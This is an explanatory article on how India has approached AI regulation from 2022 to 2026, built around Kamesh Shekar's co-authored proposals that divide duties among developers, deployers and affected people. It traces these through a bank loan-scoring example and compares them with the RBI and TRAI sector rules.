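# Kamesh Shekar on how India should regulate AI, 2022 to 2026

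## Kamesh Shekar and the choice India faced

Kamesh Shekar is an Indian technology-policy researcher at The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi, who works on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 he and his colleagues set out who should carry which duties when an AI system does harm, and what the Indian state should do about it. India had no AI law at the time. It could publish principles and leave companies to apply them, let each industry's regulator write its own rules, or pass a law covering AI in every industry. Between 2022 and 2024 the government's statements pointed towards more than one of these options, sometimes within the same few months.

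Shekar took a BA in social sciences and an MA in media and cultural studies at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, and completed a postgraduate programme in public policy at the Takshashila Institution, according to a 2023 biography from USENIX, an association for computing researchers. Before he joined The Dialogue, he was a communication associate at Dvara Research, which studies access to finance. In an undated note for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, he describes himself as a senior research associate at The Dialogue. He has also been a fellow and a youth ambassador of the Internet Society. By 2023 he was a programme manager at The Dialogue and led its privacy and data governance team. His November 2024 biography for Berlin Science Week, the latest one with a date, lists him as leading the AI team as well. Digital Watch's undated record of a panel,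 *Building the Next Wave of AI*, lists him as moderator and gives his field as AI and emerging technology, but it does not show whether he still leads both teams in late 2026.

The Dialogue, whose founding director is Kazim Rizvi, works on technology, law and society. Its work on AI principles has included a partnership with Open Loop, a programme in which Meta tests draft policies on real companies. Session notes from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2023) describe the Indian trial, in which more than ten start-ups, in fields such as health and farming, received draft guidance on making AI "human-centric" and reported whether they could understand it and act on it. Shekar was the session's rapporteur. The trial suggests that The Dialogue thought companies could put principles into practice if they had the right instructions. It also means that Meta, which has an obvious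 interest in how India regulates AI, was a partner in some of the organisation's work on the subject.

### What a bank would have to do

A single case makes the three options easier to compare. Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, and it gives women lower scores than men with the same income and repayment history. It does this because it learned from decades of lending decisions that were biased against women in the same way. The firm that built the software is the AI developer, and the bank that uses it is the AI deployer.

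Under principle-based regulation, the state announces aims, such as fairness and accountability, and leaves the means largely open. The bank might compare refusal rates for men and women, name an executive responsible for the model, and tell rejected applicants the main reason they were refused. Nobody has told it how large a gap in refusal rates is too large, or how detailed the explanation must be. If the principles are voluntary, a bank that does none of this breaks no AI rule. If a statute makes them binding, a regulator or a court decides whether the bank's choices were fair only after it has made them.

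Sector rules, or vertical regulation, would come from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises lenders. It could order banks to test a scoring model before use, say what the test must cover, and inspect the results. The RBI already licenses some financial technology firms as non-bank lenders and reaches others indirectly through the banks that use them, as Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India*. In the example, the RBI would put the duty on the bank, and the bank would pass it on to the software firm by contract. The rule could be exact because it would concern only credit. But it would not cover an insurer with a similar model, which answers to a different regulator, or an employer who screens job applicants with one and may have no sector regulator.

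A new AI law would be horizontal regulation, which applies in every sector. India already has horizontal laws, including the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and both still apply when a bank uses software. An AI law would add duties that arise from the use of AI itself. Shekar and his co-authors reviewed two foreign drafts that show what these duties might be. The European Union's proposal classed access to essential private services as high-risk and required disclosure, transparency and human oversight. Brazil's 2023 bill provided for a preliminary assessment to classify a system's risk, a duty to report serious security incidents, civil liability and a new regulator. Under a similar Indian law, the bank would first have to establish its model's risk class. It would then probably need an employee with the power to overrule the score, and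 it could face compensation claims from the women it turned away.

Such a law gives the insurer and the employer the same duties as the bank, but Parliament has to define AI in a way that lasts. Shekar and colleagues cite the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. It covered systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions but did not mention content, so on their reading it missed the generative AI that spread a few years later.

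A country need not pick only one of the three. A statute can lay down principles and leave the RBI to work out how they apply to loans, and the 2023 paper combines general principles with sector regulators in a similar way. Deciding when to act is often harder. The same paper describes two well-known difficulties. The "pacing problem" is that legislatures move more slowly than the technology. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is that a government can control a technology most easily while it is young, when its harms are still hard to see, and may have lost the chance by the time they are plain. India's record over these two years looks much like that of a government caught in this dilemma.

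### Government policy from 2022 to 2024

The principles came first, from NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank. It published a national AI strategy in June 2018, then a series of papers on responsible AI, including one in November 2022 that applied the principles to facial recognition. The papers cover the design, development and deployment of AI systems, and warn of algorithmic bias and loss of privacy. They also discuss at length subjects that have little to do with restraining AI, such as skills training and an attractive intellectual property regime. Shekar and his co-authors place the papers at the "soft touch" end of regulation, which seems right, since they don't require a bank, for example, to change anything.

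In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". At about the same time, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads national AI policy, published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that would replace the country's main internet law. The blueprint included the regulation of high-risk AI systems. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) compare the two documents in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India.

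By June the government's message had changed. According to a newspaper report of 10 June 2023 that the 2023 paper cites, a minister promised regulations for AI to keep "digital citizens" safe. Shekar and his co-authors took this to mean a separate, overarching AI regulation. That August, Mehra (2023), who teaches at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, wrote in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that India's position had "swung between extremes". Mehra thought the government should not hurry, since a comprehensive law would soon be out of date.

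In late December 2023, MeitY wrote to internet companies about misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The sharpest change came on 1 March 2024, when it issued a further advisory. The ministry told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India, a category that expressly included large language models and other generative AI. It also told them to prevent bias and discrimination in their systems. MeitY suggested a pop-up to warn users that such systems can be wrong, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray" into regulation.

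Requiring prior permission is stricter than anything in the bank example so far. Even the European proposal, as Shekar and his co-authors describe it, let a high-risk system operate if it met set requirements. MeitY wanted immediate compliance with its advisory, but advisories are not binding in Indian law, according to the IAPP account. MeitY also addressed this one to intermediaries and platforms, the categories in the existing internet law, so it is doubtful that the advisory covered a bank's internal scoring model. It was much more likely to cover a chatbot open to the public.

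MeitY withdrew the advisory after two weeks, following sharp criticism, and issued a replacement on 15 March. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a law firm's note to clients, attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text. The replacement was still in force in November 2024.

Commentators have interpreted this sequence differently. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick withdrawal as evidence of agility. Mohanty and Sahu, by contrast, wrote that the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one, causing some confusion. They attributed this to disagreement among officials. MeitY preferred a light touch, but a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report in favour of "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official who worked on AI policy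 complained that MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. One official suggested that another agency had influenced the March advisory.

That last claim rests on a single unnamed official, and MeitY would benefit if people believed it. The broader explanation is more convincing, partly because it fits the dates better than the image of a pendulum does. The statement to Parliament and the Digital India Act blueprint appeared at about the same time, which is easier to explain if several offices were each pursuing their own line than if one government was slowly changing its mind. The swings also had little legal effect. A statement, a blueprint, a minister's promise and two advisories created no binding duty specific to AI, and the bank in the lending example ended 2024 with much the same legal obligations for its model as it would have had without them.

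People outside government agreed more than the official record might suggest. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and drew on months of other discussions. None of the industry representatives supported a standalone AI law, and most of the civil society representatives also opposed a comprehensive one for the time being. Lawyers were split: some wanted to apply existing law to AI, while others thought future harms called for a separate statute. The government was still consulting. A sub-committee convened by MeitY had drafted a report on AI regulation, which was still unpublished, and the ministry was considering amending the existing internet law as a faster option than a new act.

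Policy shifted again with the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, and then moved towards legislation. On 9 July 2026, MeitY's secretary said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

### What Shekar wrote, and with whom

Shekar's reaction to most of these changes is unknown. A search found no comment by him on the March 2024 advisory, but it could easily have missed a newspaper quotation or a social media post, so this is weak evidence that he kept silent. The earliest material by him on AI regulation that has been found dates from 2023.

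The main text is the conference paper of that year, which he wrote with Jameela Sahiba, Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena, all of The Dialogue, for GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance. He is the first and corresponding author, which suggests he played a leading part, but the four do not say who wrote which passage. Four outside experts commented on the paper, including an executive at the software company SAS and a former official of India's competition authority. The copy on GigaNet's website still has a footer that reads "For internal consumption", so a later version may differ in wording.

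The paper also reflects the state of policy in the summer of 2023. The authors call the data protection law an act in one chapter and an upcoming bill in another, so they evidently wrote parts of the paper before Parliament passed the law that August and parts afterwards. For government policy on AI, they had the minister's June promise to work from. The permission rule of March 2024 was still months away, so the paper is not evidence of what Shekar thought of it.

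He co-wrote two other texts with colleagues. In CFO India's *Can AI be censored for causing exclusion, false predictions?* (2023), an opinion article of 22 September, he and Sahiba presented the paper's argument to business readers. They blamed biased outcomes on the organisations that use AI as well as on those that build it, and did not say whether India should pass a law. A note under the article describes the views as personal, so it is a slightly better guide to their own beliefs than a publication of The Dialogue would be. The other is a research paper by Rama Veda Shree, Sahiba, Bhoomika Agarwal and Shekar. Sahiba calls it a "knowledge product of The Dialogue" in *Navigating the AI Horizon*, so it represents the organisation's position as much as that of its four authors.

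The Open Loop report is a joint work of The Dialogue and Meta's programme, and Shekar recorded the discussion at its launch. He moderated the Digital Watch panel, but a moderator's questions are poor evidence of his opinions. None of these texts is his alone, and the only passage in the first person singular is his short biography for the Internet Society. It lists AI governance among his research interests, between safe harbour (the rule that shields platforms from liability for what their users post) and misinformation.

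## Principles divided among developers, deployers and the people affected

Shekar, Sahiba, Birla and Saxena argue that because detailed rules date quickly (the "pacing problem"), rules should rest on principles, which should last longer. They draw on about twenty existing sets of AI principles but object that these place most of the duties on the developer. Much less attention goes to the hospital or bank that buys the finished system and the public that lives with the results, though they think a good deal of harm starts after the system leaves the developer.

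They compare an AI system to a cylinder of cooking gas. Even if the manufacturer takes every reasonable precaution, a household can mishandle the cylinder and cause an accident. Similarly, a careful developer can sell a sound system to a deployer that misuses it, or to people who don't understand it. They therefore propose a "principle-based multistakeholder approach", with separate principles for developers, deployers and the "impact population", their term for the people who use an AI system or are affected by it.

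The gap they set out to fill is smaller than they suggest. They concede in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both give roles to several parties. By their own summary, Brazil's bill would make operators liable as well as providers. Their contribution is a finer division of duties and the idea that ordinary people should carry some of them.

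The gas cylinder comparison fits that last idea worst. A household that mishandles a cylinder has it in the kitchen, but a woman whose loan application a bank scores with software has never used that software and may not know it exists. The comparison works much better for someone using a chatbot.

### Impact and harm

The argument depends on a distinction between impact and harm. For Shekar and his co-authors, an impact is a measurable outcome of the system, such as its error rate or the difference in error rates between two groups. Harm is what follows when someone acts on the output. In the lending example, the gap between men's and women's scores is an impact, and the software firm can measure it before selling anything. The harm comes when the bank refuses a woman a loan she would have repaid.

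This means developers should concentrate on impacts, and deployers on the harm they might do by relying on them. The paper also asks developers to keep measured impact as close as possible to actual harm. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure for the lending model, since it could be high even if the model performed badly for women. Generative AI complicates the scheme because a member of the public who passes on a chatbot's false claim can do harm without a bank or hospital making a decision in between.

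The authors apply the distinction to five "adverse implications" of AI, which they chose because reported cases were somewhat more common there:

- Exclusion, where a biased system shuts out people whom society already tends to shut out.
- False predictions, such as crime forecasts that send patrols to neighbourhoods where minorities live. The mistaken forecasts then go back into the data and reinforce the pattern.
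- Copyright infringement, for instance when a model that learned from books reproduces parts of them.
- Privacy infringement, as when a Samsung employee disclosed confidential company information to a generative AI tool.
- Information disorder, which covers misinformation and disinformation, including deepfakes.

For each of the five, they use a review of existing literature to list possible causes at each stage. They don't estimate how often each cause operates, or how much of the damage comes from deployers rather than developers. The lists are good evidence that harm can begin after a system leaves its developer, but the case for moving duties away from developers depends partly on how much of the harm begins then.

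### Seven stages and their principles

The stages are adapted from life cycles published by NIST and the OECD. Five belong to the developer, one to the deployer and one to the impact population. The table gives one of the several principles that Shekar and colleagues attach to each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens | A principle in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Developer | Sets goals, assumptions and legal limits | Human-in-the-loop: consult the people whom the system will affect |
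| Collect and process data | Developer | Gathers, cleans and documents data | Data provenance: record where the data came from and what happened to it |
| Build and use model | Developer | Chooses and trains the model | Explainability: let users ask how the model reached a result |
| Verification and validation | Developer | Tests accuracy and other measures | Impact assessment: measure effects on different groups |
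| Deployment and operationalisation | Developer | Pilots the system and puts it into production | Reliability and safety: attack the system to find its faults, and build in fallbacks |
| Actual operationalisation | Deployer | Buys the system and uses its output in decisions | Human autonomy: decide where staff can overrule it |
| Direct usage | Impact population | Uses the system in daily life | Awareness: know that output can be false and what data the system collects |

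The two stages with "operationalisation" in their names are easy to confuse. The developer's stage covers the pilot and the launch, and the deployer's stage begins when, for example, a bank or school starts using the product. A company that both builds and uses a system has to follow both sets of principles. The last stage doesn't always occur, since many systems have no public users.

The same principle can require different things of different parties, and the authors give accountability as an example. For a developer, it may mean better internal processes and supervision by the board. For a deployer, it may mean processes that are open and answerable to the people affected. In the lending example, the software firm's directors would answer for their decision to release the model. The bank would audit the model periodically, keep a register of its data flows and risks, and correct or compensate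 for bad decisions. Records of the software firm's board supervision would not satisfy the bank's duty.

The authors set a stricter standard for governments than for deployers in general, whom they ask only to give priority to explainable systems. Where a government uses AI to predict reoffending or tax fraud, they recommend a model that people can understand from the way it is built, instead of a black box with an explanation added afterwards. They argue that natural justice, a legal doctrine of fair procedure, requires officials to give reasons for decisions.

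They also admit that principles can conflict. More varied training data may be fairer but contain more copyrighted work. Differential privacy, a technique that hides individuals within a dataset, can reduce the influence of small groups on the model and so make it less fair to them. Developers must "confront" such trade-offs, but the principles have no order of priority, so two conscientious firms could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed them.

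### How a biased loan decision comes about

Shekar and colleagues give credit as one example of exclusion. They cite reports that lending platforms looked at applicants' education and employment, quoted higher interest rates to people from colleges for historically disadvantaged groups, and refused some of them credit. They expect similar systems in India to pick up patriarchy and caste discrimination. The causes they list can be traced through the bank's scoring model.

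Bias against women may start with the developer's planning team, whose members might not notice that a design leaves women out if they grew up with patriarchal assumptions. It can also come from the data. Old loan files may record past decisions accurately and still carry the prejudice behind them, which the paper calls historical bias. Adding more files of the same kind only makes it worse. If the files contain too few women, or women from only one kind of household, the problem is representation bias, and more varied data would help. A firm that mistakes one for the other will probably spend money on the wrong fix.

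While building the model, the firm may choose a poor stand-in for what it wants to measure. For example, it might treat unbroken employment as a sign of reliability, which would penalise women who had stopped work to raise children. Testing should catch this unless no person reviews the results, or the firm takes its benchmark from the same skewed files, so that a model scores well by repeating past patterns.

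The bank can add faults of its own. It might use the score for a purpose the developer never intended. The authors give the example of tools for predicting reoffending that came to influence the length of prison sentences. A loan officer who already thinks women are a greater risk may take a woman's low score as confirmation. The bank may also rely on the score alone and give applicants nobody to complain to.

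In the most telling case on the list, a hospital's software confused a patient's medical history with her dog's, and she went without pain medication because doctors were afraid to overrule the system. The popular advice to keep a human in the loop may fail for the same reason. A loan officer who expects trouble for overruling the score will probably let it stand, even if the bank's written policy allows them to change it.

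The paper lists no causes of exclusion for the third group, the impact population. That seems right, since the rejected applicant did nothing to produce the result. Under the paper's general principles, she should learn that AI systems can discriminate and should describe her experience in public discussions. She would get more from duties that fall on others, such as the developer's duty to consult people like her and the bank's duty to hear complaints. For false predictions, too, the paper lists causes only for developers and deployers. In two of the five areas, then, the impact population appears as the group to which developers and deployers owe duties.

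### Audits, accreditation and the RAISE Index

Companies also need a reason to follow principles. The paper cites an IBM survey in which about 80 per cent of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business, but fewer than a quarter of the organisations had put the principles into practice. Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents said their company's actions consistently matched its principles.

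Shekar and colleagues propose using market incentives to encourage firms to follow the principles. They argue that uniform rules might make firms comply, at a cost, without getting them to cooperate. They suggest that an independent agency audit developers and deployers against the principles assigned to each. The government, or a body it authorises, would then accredit firms for a nominal fee, giving them a competitive edge. They want the standard to be "aspirational", so that firms do more for the people affected, and the process to protect trade secrets. Sector regulators would adapt the principles to their own industries, and a single AI law could come in the long term.

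In January 2026, the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, launched a tool with a similar purpose, the Responsible AI Standard and Ethics (RAISE) Index. It launched the index at the World Economic Forum in Davos together with Aikam, a new autonomous state body for AI, as reported in Digital Watch's *Telangana launches Aikam to scale AI deployment*. The index measures responsible practice across the AI life cycle.

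The panel that Shekar moderated on 20 February 2026 opened with a presentation of the index. The presenter appears in Digital Watch's transcript only as "Moderator", but he was probably Phani Nagarjuna, whom Analytics India Magazine names as Aikam's founding chief executive, since Rizvi later mentioned that a "Fani" had talked at the beginning. The speaker said that Aikam and The Dialogue had developed the index over the previous year and a half. Companies can use it to test systems in development or in use, and the assessment changes with a company's maturity. It combines requirements from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and guidance from Singapore and the United Kingdom, so that a firm working in several countries needs only one assessment. The speaker expected pilots and consultation to change this first edition.

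None of that description comes from Shekar. No publication found from The Dialogue names the people who wrote the index, lists its questions or explains its scoring, so his role in it, if any, is unknown. It is also unclear whether the index separates the duties of deployers from those of developers, which was the main idea of 2023. The speaker described a self-assessment by companies, which is a weaker check than an independent audit. However, Telangana also offers start-ups a protected environment in which to test their systems on government data, and those tests are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire.

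Shekar spoke briefly on the panel. After Arundhati Bhattacharya of the software company Salesforce described an office, set up in 2014, that reviews every product before release, he replied that technical measures could not solve the problem alone and that "organizational ethics and organizational ethos" mattered too. Later he said that responsible AI could be one of a product's selling points, and that "we", presumably The Dialogue, keep making this argument. This resembles the competitive edge that he and his co-authors hoped accreditation would bring.

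### Where the division comes under strain

The public's duties are the boldest part of the scheme and the least convincing. Under the scheme, people should understand how AI systems store their data, follow research papers and webinars, check claims against several credible sources, and examine their own biases. They should also know that many developers and deployers work on the principle of "buyer beware". This is a lot to ask of busy people, and even more of those who can't read the language the warnings are written in.

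Shekar and colleagues answer that help from companies and the state is essential, and that awareness programmes must meet the needs of children, older people, disabled people and gender minorities. In their notice for a 2023 session at the Internet Governance Forum, The Dialogue and Meta's Open Loop programme also acknowledged that companies have more power and information than the communities they consult, and that opaque AI can widen that gap. Better information doesn't give people more choice, however. A borrower who understands credit scoring may still have to accept whichever model her bank uses, so it makes little sense to expect her to guard against its flaws as if she had bought it herself.

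Several of the faults listed under the impact population also begin with the developer or deployer. One user copies protected text without credit because the developer didn't build in citations, and another can't defend her privacy because the deployer has nobody to handle complaints. The remaining demands on users are narrower and quite reasonable: not to feed a system lies to distort its training, spread its false claims or type secrets into it. Even there, changing the settings may achieve more than teaching users. Karna Chokshi, a start-up founder on the February panel, argued that most customers keep whatever setting they are given, so companies should not train models on customer data by default.

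Dividing responsibility may also make it harder to say who pays. The paper calls on governments to recognise "distributed accountability", meaning that responsibilities and liabilities vary with the impact and harm each party could cause, but it gives no rule for dividing them. If the rejected applicant sues, the software firm could say that the bank used the score for a purpose it was never meant for, while the bank could say that the firm's tests missed the bias, and both may be telling the truth. Under the paper's proposals, developers should also map unintended consequences in advance, so a misuse that the firm could have foreseen may count against both companies.

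The map of stages would help a court here, because each stage produces records of who tested what and who received which warning. It would not tell the court whether to split the compensation by fault or to let the woman recover everything from the bank and leave the two companies to divide the cost between themselves. The second rule would suit her better, since she can't find out what happened inside either company. The paper comes close to that rule by telling deployers to provide redress, possibly including compensation, but it doesn't say whether a bank must pay for a fault that began with its supplier.

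The authors offer no evidence that voluntary audits change what companies do, and the IBM survey gives some reason for doubt. Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie India study, later interviewed more than a dozen experts on AI self-regulation and found continuing scepticism, especially among civil society organisations. He still favours voluntary measures, but wants companies rewarded for taking them, for example by making them a condition of government contracts and public AI funding. He also suggests transparency reports, and voluntary audits "where feasible". These proposals are drawn from interviews, so they don't show that the rewards work. India has nonetheless moved some way towards voluntary measures. Under its 2025 guidelines, companies are expected to obey existing law and adopt voluntary codes on privacy, fairness and transparency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad To Play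 Key Role As Test-Bed For India’s ‘Light-Touch’ AI Rules*.

Accreditation will probably work best where the buyer is large and has something to lose. Ankush Sabharwal, who sells AI systems to Indian public bodies and the army, told the February panel that enterprises want trust, scale and security more than innovation. He has an interest in saying so, but a bank would plausibly prefer an accredited supplier. The bank probably has less reason to seek accreditation for its own treatment of applicants, because people choose a lender mostly by its interest rate and whether it will lend to them, and an applicant it has turned away has no business to take elsewhere. The 2023 proposal specifies no penalty for a bank that never seeks accreditation.

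## Sector rules and coordination between regulators

A bank that never seeks accreditation is still regulated by the RBI and subject to several general laws. In the part of their 2023 paper on what the state should do, Shekar and colleagues worry that many Indian laws and regulators already cover AI, and that nothing requires those regulators to interpret a principle such as fairness in the same way.

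### The laws that already apply

The authors expected the new data protection law, which applies across sectors, to cover many AI developers as "data fiduciaries", roughly organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. The firm that builds the loan-scoring model would then have to collect only the data it needs and use it only for its stated purpose. Patent, trademark, copyright, competition and consumer law also apply to developers and deployers, though none is about AI.

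Vertical rules apply to specific activities, and the paper's main example comes from financial technology. An AI company that acts as a payment aggregator, collecting customers' payments and passing them on to merchants, needs the RBI's authorisation and must follow its technical and security recommendations. A licensed non-bank lender and a bank's software supplier could use much the same technology, but each of the three companies would have a different relationship with the RBI. A website that uses AI to compare insurance policies may need approval from the insurance regulator instead.

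Shekar and colleagues expect that some regulators would recognise their principles and others would ignore them, and that those that recognised them would produce slightly different versions. Firms would not know what compliance required, and might practise regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business to fall under the laxest regulator. Suppose the insurance regulator accepted a general note on how a system ranks policies, while the RBI demanded a specific reason for every refused loan. A company selling insurance and loans through one app would have to meet two different requirements for explanations, and would have a motive to present a borderline product as insurance.

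The authors cite no Indian case of either uncertainty or arbitrage. Uncertainty seems more likely, since a bank can't leave the RBI for a more lenient supervisor. Arbitrage is a risk mainly among financial start-ups, which can choose to seek their own licence or work through a licensed bank.

### The coordination plan

Shekar and colleagues favour a single AI regulation for India in the long term. Until then, they want regulators and policymakers to coordinate, starting with an agreed definition of AI, because the definition determines which products the rules cover. Agreeing on one is hard. In a 2025 survey for the RBI, lenders reported that their "AI" was mostly simple rule-based models that don't learn and moderately complex machine learning. The committee that used the survey took its definition from the OECD's updated text, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce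 outputs, now including generated content. It is debatable whether a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone below a certain income, infers anything and so counts as AI under that definition.

Next, regulators would remove overlaps and conflicts between laws. The paper's example is the privacy officer whom the largest data fiduciaries must appoint. If other AI rules lead a bank to appoint a second officer whose work includes privacy, someone has to decide how to divide their responsibilities. The paper also proposes extending non-technology laws so that, for instance, a consumer authority would recognise the separate duties of developers, deployers and the people affected. It compares these measures to proposals by India's Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission to consolidate parts of financial regulation.

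Finally, each sector's regulator would adapt the common principles to its own industry. The paper treats this as a separate level of coordination, so the RBI would not necessarily have to wait for every general law to be in order.

The plan does not say who would run it. Regulators with different legal mandates would have to agree on a definition and give up some of their own interpretations, and no one could decide the matter if they refused. According to Chambers' *MeitY unveils India’s approach towards regulating artificial intelligence*, the 2025 national guidelines at least provide for coordinating bodies, while leaving regulation to the sectors.

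### One principle in finance and healthcare

Rama Veda Shree, Sahiba, Bhoomika Agarwal and Shekar set out to write guidelines for individual sectors in *Towards Trustworthy AI: Sectoral Guidelines for Responsible Adoption*, a study for The Dialogue that Sahiba summarised in March 2024. They reviewed existing AI regulations and drew out nine principles, under which an AI system should be fair, safe, reliable, and sustainable for society and the environment. It should protect personal data, leave people free to decide for themselves, and be transparent, so that people can understand how it reaches a result. The organisations behind it should be accountable and subject to oversight, and people should be able to contest its decisions.

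The four authors then worked out technical and non-technical measures for finance and healthcare. For transparency in finance, Sahiba lists documentation, audits and the choice of model as technical measures, and regulatory compliance, ethical AI committees and user education as non-technical ones. In the lending example, the software firm might record what data it trained the model on, and the bank might give up a little accuracy for a model whose reasoning its staff can follow.

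In healthcare, the technical measures for the same principle are interpretable systems, third-party audits and easy-to-use interfaces. The non-technical measures are collaboration with experts, informed consent, and training for health professionals and students. For example, before a patient agrees to treatment, a hospital might tell her that software helped read her scan. It might also teach her doctor when to doubt the result.

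The technical lists for finance and healthcare are similar. Both include audits, and choosing a suitable model in finance is much the same as using an interpretable one in a hospital. The sectors differ more in what people have to do, since healthcare can build on the established practice of informed consent. This suggests that a common principle needs a good deal of adapting for staff and customers, but less for engineers. Sahiba also notes that one tool can serve several principles, which should reduce the work for a firm that has to meet all nine.

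Her summary calls the third group "end-users", which is narrower than the 2023 term "impact population". Taken literally, "end-users" excludes the woman whose loan application the bank scores, because she never uses the software.

### What the regulators have done since

The RBI (2025) published the FREE-AI committee's report on the "responsible and ethical enablement" of AI in finance. The committee proposed seven principles, including fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint", and made 26 recommendations. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) used the same seven principles for the whole country. The 2023 paper imagined sector regulators adapting common principles, but a committee for one sector proposed these first.

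Much of the committee's work resembled the paper's proposal to extend older rules. It reviewed existing RBI directions for gaps. The digital lending guidelines already require lenders to assess borrowers' creditworthiness in an auditable way, and the committee thought this could apply to AI. When a bank runs a purchased model itself, the committee does not count this as outsourcing, and the bank's own controls apply. When a bank hands a whole service to a contractor that uses AI, outsourcing rules apply, but the agreements do not explicitly cover AI risks. The committee suggested adding contract clauses on bias and requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI. It also suggested that lenders tell borrowers when AI assesses them, and that customers have a way to contest the result.

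A survey of 612 supervised institutions gives some idea of how much this would change. Only 127 were using or developing AI. Of these, 35 per cent checked for bias and fairness, but only during development, and 18 per cent kept audit logs. Most of those without logs would have had little record to show a woman who suspected that a model had marked her down.

The committee also answered a question that the 2023 paper left open, at least for finance, by saying that the bank must compensate a customer for any loss its AI causes. In return, supervisors should be more lenient about a first failure if the bank had tested, audited and reported properly. A rejected applicant would not have to work out whether the bank or its supplier was at fault, but she would still have to show that the refusal caused her a loss.

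The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) followed on 30 October 2026 with draft guidelines, which it presented as a way to apply the national guidelines consistently in telecommunications (IANS, *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks*, 2026). EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the duties, and Kumar's *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (2026) gives examples of how operators might rate their systems. Operators would have to report the more serious incidents, but TRAI has not yet defined the severity levels or set deadlines, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

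| | Finance: FREE-AI report, 2025 | Telecom: draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Banks and other institutions under the RBI | Licensed operators and firms authorised to build or run networks |
| Internal policy | Board approves it and reviews it at least yearly | Board or equivalent body approves it; firm reviews it at least yearly |
| Example of high risk | Deciding who gets credit | Managing network traffic |
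| Before use | A team independent of the developers evaluates the product | A designated officer approves the system after validation and impact assessments |
| Purchased AI | The institution remains responsible | The operator remains responsible |
| Incidents | Prompt reports, with tolerance for honest disclosure | Record all; report critical and high-severity ones to TRAI |
| Legal status | Recommendations to regulators and industry | Not binding; comments were due by 27 November |

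Both texts, like the proposals by Shekar and his co-authors, have regulators adapt general principles and give deployers duties of their own. This similarity is not evidence of influence. The FREE-AI committee's reference list includes neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 study, and much of the common ground comes from older international work. Another shared idea is rewarding good conduct. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sankar, a deputy governor of the RBI, called for incentives that would let firms see governance as a competitive advantage, which is close to the 2023 paper's case for accreditation.

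There are also clear differences. Both regulators place nearly all the responsibility on the deployer and regulate developers mainly through the companies that buy from them. Neither expects the public to keep up with research papers. The FREE-AI committee wants banks to run the awareness campaigns, and it seems better to give them that duty.

The inconsistency that worried Shekar and colleagues is already visible on a small scale. The FREE-AI committee suggests treating customer-facing chatbots as medium risk, while Kumar, in an example, puts a telecom chatbot for routine queries in "a lower-risk category", which could mean medium or low. The committee's sample incident form has three levels of impact, and TRAI proposes four levels of severity. A group that owned both a mobile network and a lender might have to classify the same failure twice. Each company's board would also set its own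 risk classes within these outlines, so two banks could rate the same model differently even if the regulators used identical wording.

### What sector rules do well, and where they stop

The best argument for sector rules is that the regulators already have powers. The RBI can withhold an authorisation, inspect a bank and penalise it, and it could make many of the FREE-AI changes by amending existing directions. A new statute would have to go through Parliament first. The FREE-AI committee also reported experts' view that a single law for all AI is more consistent but less flexible.

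Sector regulators also know their industries. An official who knew AI but had never supervised a phone network might not think to raise the concerns that TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, raised in September 2026. He asked whether telecom services could continue if a function that depends on AI became unavailable, and he warned about systems that wrongly identify a legitimate consumer or business as harmful, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

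However, a regulator can know its industry well without understanding AI. The FREE-AI committee conceded that regulators who don't understand the technology may leave blind spots or hold back useful products, and recommended training them. Companies can also have mixed motives for preferring their own regulator. RJIL (2022), the company behind the Reliance Jio network, told TRAI in a submission that it favoured sector regulators guided by an advisory body. It also wanted TRAI to withhold recommendations until that body and a set of principles existed, so the approach it favoured would have started with a delay.

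Sector rules can also protect people unevenly, even within one industry. The FREE-AI committee wants lighter compliance for AI that brings underserved people into the financial system, and mentions loans under 100,000 rupees. It still insists on fairness and on decisions clear enough to rule out discrimination. But first-time borrowers are among the people worst represented in old loan files, and a lender that faces fewer checks is less likely to notice if its AI misjudges them. The committee's eight members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India but nobody from a consumer organisation. Suvendu Pati, the RBI official who was its member secretary, later described the RBI's approach as enabling adoption rather than restricting it (Digital Watch, *How the Global South Is Accelerating AI Adoption*, 2026).

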